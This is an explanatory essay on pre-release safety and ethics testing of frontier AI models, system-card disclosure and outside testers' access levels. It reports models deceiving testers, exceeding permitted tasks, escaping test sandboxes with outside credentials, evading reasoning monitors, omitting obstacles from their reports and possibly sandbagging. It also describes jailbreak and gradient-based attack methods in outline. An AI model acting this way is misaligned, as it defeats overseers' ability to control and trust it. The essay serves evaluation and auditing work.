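# Releasing AI Models Before Outsiders Can Check Their Safety and Ethics Tests

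## How AI models are tested before release, and what it means to verify the tests

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large AI models. The companies that train these models, called developers, test them before release. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others examine how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies to its users. The results matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model and summarises the tests.

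The public learns about most pre-release tests of AI models from the company that will earn money from the release. Outside organisations, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, also test some models beforehand, on terms they agree with the developer. Critics want developers to hold models back until outsiders can check the results. How reasonable that demand is depends a good deal on what counts as checking.

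### From the end of training to the system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is about 200 pages long and usually makes clear who ran each test. Anthropic offers the same trained model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards to limit harmful use. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

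Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic tests checkpoints (it calls them "snapshots"), which are versions of the model saved at various points in training. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Anthropic keeps the checkpoints and the full logs of their tests inside the company.

Developers typically assess the gravest risks in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. They first run capability evaluations, structured tests of whether the model can do something dangerous. If it can, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, some with material written by outside organisations. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81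 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Specialists in biology and chemistry also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. The public sees the scores and ratings from this step, but not the transcripts.

Anthropic's staff then tested the model's behaviour by giving it harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. It responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time on its own, and 99.53% with the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai. In tests of longer conversations, another Claude model played the user. Employees also used the new model in their own work under monitoring, which caught it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI, the developer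 of ChatGPT, has introduced tests of whether a model stays within its authorised limits. GPT-6 Astra had to pass them before staff could use it internally, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Testers also try to break the model's safeguards. Fable 5.1 has a two-part filter for hacking requests. A detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to another AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic hired outside firms for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it and reported 11 candidate breaks. According to Anthropic, none was a working attack built with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions the testers did build one with the help of a weaker model. The firm gave its findings to Anthropic,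 whose system card has a paragraph on them.

If a test goes badly, the developer can make changes and test again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing, described this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An example came to light in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were worse in early tests than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse.

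The developer makes the release decision. At Anthropic, outside testers contribute evidence and the company weighs it. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It admitted some uncertainty about this judgment, and released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Governments may also have a say. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through a voluntary White House review. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that officials had requested no changes to the model's safety measures, though this is his account of what they concluded.

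Internal tests can lead a developer to shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned launch. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in these tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection concerns who has the authority to decide, so it would hold even if every internal test were perfect.

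### Safety tests and ethics tests

Safety testing covers misuse, dangerous capabilities and unauthorised actions by the model. Ethics testing covers how the model treats people, including bias, privacy, honesty, emotional dependence and the treatment of minors. Developers do not always divide tests this way. Anthropic, for example, puts child safety, mental health and political even-handedness in a chapter on "safeguards and harmlessness".

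The Virology Capabilities Test is a typical safety test. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. It consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, with images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. These scores only measure how well the experts and the model answered questions. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether tests of this kind measure the ability to make a weapon or only a good knowledge of microbiology.

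One example of an ethics test is OpenAI's test for users under 18. OpenAI forbids its model to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest examples it could derive from real use, switched on the protections for teenagers, and scored the replies in six categories, including emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI cautions that the scores don't measure how often bad replies occur in ordinary use.

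A virology question has the same right answer no matter who wrote it, but the test for teenagers measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's own rules. An outsider therefore has to check both whether the score is accurate and whether the rules are good. A psychologist or a parent may be better able to judge the rules than a software tester. Honesty is a matter of both ethics and safety, because a model that misreports its own work misleads users and is harder to control. OpenAI treated such misreporting by GPT-6.1 Astra as a safety matter.

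### Four degrees of verifiability

Test results fall into four levels by how well outsiders can verify them. At the lowest, the developer only states the result. At the second, it also publishes its method and data. At the third, a named independent party examines confidential evidence and publishes a finding. At the highest, anyone can repeat the test. A result is publicly verifiable if people with no stake in the developer can check it from published evidence or rely on the published finding of a named independent party, so the developer's statement alone does not qualify.

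Readers must take much of what system cards report on trust. Only Anthropic holds the conversations behind its 0.01% figure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and readers cannot check that result either. Such numbers can be wrong even when a company reports them in good faith. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had run them with a faulty configuration.

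When a developer publishes its test methods, outsiders can criticise them. Anthropic describes in some detail how it used ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. According to that description, the model under test also judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw, which is a reasonable concern. Careful readers can find smaller problems too. Anthropic writes in its summary of the risk findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but its account of the biology tests attributes several scores to an earlier helpful-only version. Only someone with the test logs could establish which scores those were. Researchers have begun to review system cards systematically. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces one such review, in which a research centre assessed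 how transparent and verifiable the documents were, without testing the models.

An independent party with confidential access can also rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they are supposed to, or examine the reasoning that leads from the scores to the decision. The public gains from this only if the party reports freely and in its own name. Trajectory Labs is a named outside firm, but the system card gives Anthropic's reading of the 11 candidate breaks. Unless the firm publishes its own account, the public is still relying on the developer. Contracts can also limit what testers publish. OpenAI reviews and approves its testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A report published under such terms may be sound, but readers cannot tell what an unapproved version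 would have contained.

To repeat a test, outsiders need the questions, the scoring rules, the same model and the same settings. ExploitGym is public, but Anthropic's scores on it come from Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Someone who ran it on Fable 5.1 would mostly be measuring Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the filter flags a request. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic also ran, is easier to repeat because its questions are public and unlikely to set off a filter for hacking or biology. Even then, results will differ slightly between runs because a model does not give the same answer every time.

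Some tests cannot safely be opened for anyone to repeat. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and evade DNA manufacturers' order screening. To let anyone repeat it, SecureBio and Anthropic would have to publish the tasks and the criteria for success. For several of the biology scores, Anthropic would also have to release the helpful-only model. A good answer to such a test is a partial recipe, and a detailed marking scheme would help a malicious user improve a bad answer.

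Both developers and their would-be auditors accept this limit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that full reproducibility may be infeasible where test techniques reveal sensitive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, and proposes that independent experts examine the secret material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. Each side has an interest in its position, since developers like confidentiality and several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI. The case for keeping biological test material secret is strong regardless of who makes it, but it does not cover every detail of the testing. For example, revealing how long testers had with a model would not help anyone build a virus. SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business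 days with GPT-6 Astra before release, as NPR reported.

### Three positions on when to release

People who object to releasing models before outsiders can check the tests may want different rules. The strictest would let a developer release a model only after anyone can check its results. No developer could follow this rule literally, because the public cannot repeat a test on a model it cannot use, and giving the public access means releasing the model. Giving a limited group early access would let only that group check the results. A more sensible rule would require developers to publish their methods and harmless data before launch, though even this rule needs an exception for biology.

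A second position is that release should wait until a qualified independent party has checked the evidence and reported. This position involves no contradiction, and it allows secret evidence to stay secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Someone would have to decide who is qualified and how much they must examine. Someone would also have to decide whether the developer may release the model after an unfavourable report, because the requirement is much weaker if the developer only has to wait for the report and doesn't have to pass.

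Outsiders already test some AI models before release, but not to this standard. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR and the consultancy Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Using that version probably errs on the safe side when testing for dangerous capabilities, but it tells the public less about how the released model behaves.

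The remaining position is to release models first and verify them during use. The best argument for this is that tests before release predict real behaviour poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that results are hard to generalise beyond the test settings. The problem may be growing, since suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Fable 5.2's output than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Observing models in use avoids some of that difficulty, but people may be harmed before anyone notices a fault. It also matters who sees the results. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised behaviour whenever outside customers let the model use tools, but if only OpenAI sees the results, the public still has to rely on the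 developer's account.

AI models can be checked both before and after release. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep audits, extra reviews when a company releases a new model, and continuous automated monitoring because, they argue, an audit finding can go out of date within days. The dispute is over whether a launch should wait for the independent checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI still decide that themselves.

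## What companies publish about their safety and ethics tests

As long as developers decide for themselves whether to wait for outside checks, most people can judge a model's tests only from what the developer publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a great deal, including results that make their models look bad, while other developers publish much less. Even OpenAI sometimes publishes a precise percentage with little of the information needed to check it.

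### When system cards appear and what they contain

In 2025, critics complained mostly that system cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its card, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Smaller gaps have appeared since. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the Pro version.

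Anthropic and OpenAI now generally publish a model's system card when they release the model. Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the same day as the model. Customers can therefore see the results when they start using a model, but outsiders have no time to raise problems before the launch. Four days after the GPT-6.2 launch, the blogger Stephen Turner wrote in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that he was still reading the document. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before the launch, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was not published until 15 days after the launch. Until then, readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work.

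Developers also revise their cards. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card after two days, mostly fixing small errors such as the wrong model name on some figures. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September. Six days after the launch, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI lists its revisions in a public log, which is good practice, but people who read the card only at launch missed an important caveat.

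The GPT-6.2 card names its tests and explains what many of them measure. In one, the model receives code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find out what went wrong. In another, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. According to the passages that Turner quotes, OpenAI built Bio-Probe from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, which is a small sample, though OpenAI does disclose its size.

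OpenAI also reports failures. Infobae notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol leave obstacles out of reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that in some tests Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He credits OpenAI with reporting some of the setbacks plainly, but wants more curiosity about why scores fell.

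The card also names outside testers and includes results that conflict with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is speculation, but readers can debate it only because OpenAI published the conflicting results.

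Anthropic gives considerable detail about some of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of Fable 5.2. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Readers still have to trust Anthropic about how realistic the scenarios were, and the model's greater suspicion of being tested may explain part of the improvement.

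### How other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, ten of which concern information sharing. The experts used public documents and a voluntary company survey. The table gives some of the grades for six of the companies, on the American scale from A to F.

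| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |

Every company in the table has an information sharing grade at least as high as its overall grade. Anthropic's grade is clearly higher than OpenAI's and Google's on information sharing but the same as theirs on risk assessment, so a company's openness is a poor guide to the quality of its tests.

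The reviewers' comments explain some of the low grades. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research, and no procedure linking dangerous results to release decisions. Alibaba has not published a safety framework, which is a policy on which risks a company tests for and how it responds to them. But the reviewers thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They want Meta to add a way to audit its published framework. Google has extended its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned behaviour, but the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

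The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades on 3 June 2026, before the launches of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published the average but kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check the index either. The panel judged the companies' practices from documents and survey answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

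A second index measures only transparency. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including facts about training data and the use of their models. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies, which averaged 41 points. IBM came first with 95. DeepSeek had 32 and Alibaba 26, and xAI tied for last with 14. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

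The average was 17 points lower than the year before, though part of this fall probably comes from stricter indicators rather than reduced disclosure. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers had to gather the information on Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI themselves.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. They had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. For anyone using the index now, the age of the models it assessed is a bigger problem. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 among them, and newer models have replaced all four.

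A high transparency score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company can be completely open about bad results. A company with a high score may still have published little about its testing, since many of the points are for other things. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is not necessarily open in other respects. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the models in question, and all three finished in the bottom half. Outsiders could run their own tests on these models, but they could not learn from the weights alone how the developer had tested them.

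### What companies publish about ethics

OpenAI publishes results on minors, emotional dependence and medical advice in the same documents as its safety results. In the tests for users under 18, GPT-6 Astra improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. These tests were run with the protections for teenagers turned on, but ChatGPT applies those protections only when OpenAI's system knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Readers can therefore learn little from the scores about how the model responds to a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult.

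OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced new benchmarks for emotional dependence after an update to ChatGPT. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the update, which OpenAI says reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Because these experts were helping to improve the product, someone else would have to verify how well the update worked.

Tests of medical advice are easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update of two smaller models, has sections on HealthBench and on mental health tests with simulated users. OpenAI made HealthBench public in 2025, so outsiders can repeat it on a released model. They can also repeat the bias benchmark that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1.

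OpenAI's tests for biological and cyber risk have more consequences inside the company than its tests for bias or emotional dependence. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework sets thresholds named High and Critical for these risks, and a model that reaches either one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI may still fix a model that does badly on bias or emotional dependence, but the framework has no thresholds for these and doesn't require it to act. The outside testers that Mowshowitz names from the GPT-6.2 card also worked on the framework's risks. SecureBio and Sequitur tested for biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular tested for hacking risks.

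This imbalance has a reasonable defence, since a biological attack could kill a very large number of people. But far more users will ask a chatbot about their health or confide in it when they are lonely than will plan such an attack. Publishing a test of emotional dependence would also do little to help an attacker, so ethics tests should be easier to open to outsiders than weapons tests. Developers have less excuse for keeping the details of ethics tests private.

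### Checking one refusal rate

Two days before GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave an early account of the model's safeguards. OpenAI had tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. On a set of jailbreaks about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. To check these figures, an outsider would need:

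- The prompts. OpenAI does not identify the set in the post. The system card describes a jailbreak test covering cyberattacks, biology and violence, but the 91.5% may come from a different one. In the card's test, AI attackers wrote the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models naturally score lower on such prompts. If the 59% comes from prompts of this kind, the comparison makes Astra's improvement look larger than it would on a neutral set.
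- The grading rule. A model might decline to write an attack but explain how one would work, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal. It also matters whether people or another AI model did the grading.
- The model version. OpenAI does not say in the post which checkpoint of Astra it tested. It notes in the card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.
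- The safeguard settings. OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without the separate filters that protect the finished product. It also makes Astra refuse more for accounts that it considers risky, and an outsider would need to know whether that stricter setting was on.
- The number of trials. A rate of 91.5% could mean 183 refusals out of 200 or 1,830 out of 2,000. The number of attempts per request matters as well. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time.
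- The runs that OpenAI left out, if there were any. A tester can have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crash or a wrong setting, but readers can't judge the reasons if they don't know about the run.

The model version and settings can change a test result completely. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. An early variant with the separate filters off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. These are all refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra", so a reader who saw only one of them could be badly misled.

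OpenAI gives more detail in the GPT-6 Astra card than in the earlier post. The card reports jailbreak scores with 95% confidence intervals, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. This helps show that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. But the prompts targeted older models, so the comparison with those models is still unfair.

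### Reasons for withholding details

Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep jailbreak prompts secret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's test, and anyone with the prompts could try them on Sol or on another company's weaker model. But an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how many prompts there were or which filters were off. OpenAI could also describe the types of attack in general terms and publish a few examples that no longer work on any model still in use.

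Sometimes the need for secrecy is temporary. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that the flaws are going through responsible disclosure, which gives software makers time to fix a flaw before the public learns the details. Once they have fixed these flaws, there is much less reason to withhold an account of what the model did.

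Developers also worry about contamination, in which a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data and the model can score well from memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Astra later succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on an internal test, which appears to be the same one or a close variant. The drop shows why a developer would want fresh material, though the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit.

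Contamination is a reason to hide the questions and answers of a test that is still in use, but not its size. OpenAI disclosed the size of both this test and Bio-Probe, and it could do the same for its jailbreak set. It could also publish tests after it retires them. It has dropped two older tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models nearly always pass them, so contamination is no longer much of an objection to releasing those.

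Privacy matters more for the ethics tests. OpenAI draws many of its hardest examples from real use of its products, and users who told a chatbot about an eating disorder did not agree to have their conversations published in a benchmark. OpenAI could instead publish invented conversations that raise the same difficulties, with the rules for grading them. Psychologists could then judge whether the rules make sense without seeing anyone's messages.

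Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some test material than other material. OpenAI tests whether a model can find research mistakes by using logs of its own failed experiments, and those logs could save a competitor months of work. The size and architecture of a model may also be valuable to rivals. IBM, which scored 95, discloses nearly everything on the transparency researchers' list and still sells its models, though it has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable model. But even a company in that competition would lose very little by disclosing how many times it ran a jailbreak test.

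## What outside testers are allowed to see, and for how long

A developer can give an outside tester access to things it would never publish, such as its jailbreak prompts or a version of the model without safeguards. The tester may then be able to settle questions that a reader of the system card can't. How many questions the tester can settle depends on how much access and time the developer allows. In practice, most testers see much less than employees do and have days rather than weeks.

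The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access is full access to the model's internal workings, and grey-box access covers everything in between. "Outside-the-box" information is information held outside the model, including training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

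### Black-box access

The simplest black-box access gives testers what paying customers get, but earlier. Developers often give testers more than this. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) still call access black-box when testers can query several checkpoints, use a helpful-only version, switch the filters off or read the model's raw reasoning. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off.

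If the finished product gives a useless answer about a virus, a tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is declining to share it. Reading the model's reasoning or turning off the filters helps distinguish the two. With this access, testers can find dangerous capabilities, working jailbreaks and bad behaviour that shows up in replies.

Outside testers will miss faults that appear only in response to prompts they don't think to try. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Rare faults are also hard to catch. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes that request 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but a product with millions of users could produce it regularly.

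A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. METR warned in 2025 that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites that warning as a reason to give evaluators access to model weights, since queries alone can miss some risks.

Ordinary black-box access reveals little about how a model works, so testers have little to leak. A version without safeguards is more dangerous because a malicious tester, or someone who stole a tester's login, could use it to plan a cyberattack. Such versions can also cause problems for honest testers. OpenAI reports 19 events in which models went beyond the agreed scope of a UK AISI hacking test, which was run with filters off and live internet access. Two of those events involved OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

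### Grey-box and white-box access

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Black-box testers see only the tokens the model picks, while grey-box testers may also see the probabilities, usually as logarithms. They can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a particular reply to work out how likely that reply is, so they could measure the probability of a one-in-10,000 answer in a single pass instead of generating replies until it appears. This works best for short, fixed answers, such as those in a multiple-choice test, because a model can word a harmful explanation in countless ways.

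Testers may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their choice. Safety training can leave dangerous knowledge in place and only train the model not to use it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training, so it gives testers a better idea of the most a model could do if someone misused it. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, so an evaluation report should list what the testers could do instead of relying on the label.

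With white-box access, testers can also see activations (the values inside the network as it processes a prompt) and gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Gradients make it much easier to search for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, because a program can compute which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely, apply them and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human red-teamer would almost never think of them. Testers can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes brings out behaviour that no prompt has triggered.

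Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the replies that self-described conservatives and liberals receive, but finding no difference in those examples is weak evidence about others. With white-box access, the auditor can try to train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If this proves impossible, the auditor has much better evidence that the model doesn't pander. If the classifier works, the result is harder to interpret, since the activations might contain information about the user's politics that doesn't affect the replies.

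White-box methods also have limits. Researchers are still working out how far to trust tools for interpreting activations, and examining a model's internals can't show why its developer chose to release it. Most of the evidence that these methods find more faults comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

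Someone with enough log-probabilities can also infer details of a model's architecture, which competitors would like to know. The worst case is theft of the weights, because the thief could run the model without any filters and the developer could not take it back. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers doesn't fully prevent this. Casper and colleagues point out that a tester could do little with a small subset of the weights, but might reconstruct some weights from other data, such as the products of weights and activations.

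### Information about how a company built and tested a model

Outside-the-box information is especially useful for ethics testing because some faults are easier to find in a company's records than in its model. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows that a developer trained its model on judgments from an unrepresentative group of people can look for the biases that group might introduce.

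Outsiders who can see records of a company's internal tests can concentrate on what the company has not covered and check whether it published only its better results. Even a small disclosure can be useful. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it, but a company that makes a specific statement is easier to hold accountable than one that says nothing.

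Documents can't show how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has recorded, and testers often can't verify them. Sharing them can also be more sensitive than giving access to the model, since they may include biology transcripts, jailbreak prompts and trade secrets that developers have good reason to keep from the public. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

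### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Testers can't examine the parts of the system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match its reasoning. When a black-box test does find a fault, it gives the developer few clues about the cause. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should say what access they had, and that white-box access and outside-the-box information allow much closer scrutiny.

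Part of this argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because several developers let testers switch filters off, which makes it easier to study the model and the filters separately. The other objections still apply. Changing the settings on an API, the connection through which a tester's software sends prompts, cannot show testers which prompts they have failed to think of.

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it is hard to see why there would always be a better way. A more modest defence of black-box testing is that it is practical. An evaluator can put the same questions to models from different companies and compare the scores, as SecureBio does with its virology test. Regulators could also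 require such a test without knowing how each model works. White-box methods need more specialised staff and more adaptation to each model, and they put more secrets at risk.

This is a convincing defence of black-box testing as a minimum. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Casper also co-wrote the January 2026 paper with Charnock, which treats black-box access as suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. But black-box tests are much better at finding dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. Testers need only one set of working cyberattack instructions to show that the model can produce them, but if they get none in a week, they may just have used the wrong prompts.

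Readers need to know what access the testers had. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the type and level of access, as well as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

### Three proposed levels of access

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make it more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

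| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; custom training objectives; direct access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions and tools; broad topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Detailed internal test methods; non-public settings | Full internal reports and transcripts; breakdown of training data; filter thresholds |
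| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The paper matches the levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is an interpretation, and the paper says others could read the Code differently. It argues that AL2 is already within developers' reach, and the precedents it cites are encouraging. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design and known weaknesses. A developer would still have to give one evaluator all of this access before a single launch.

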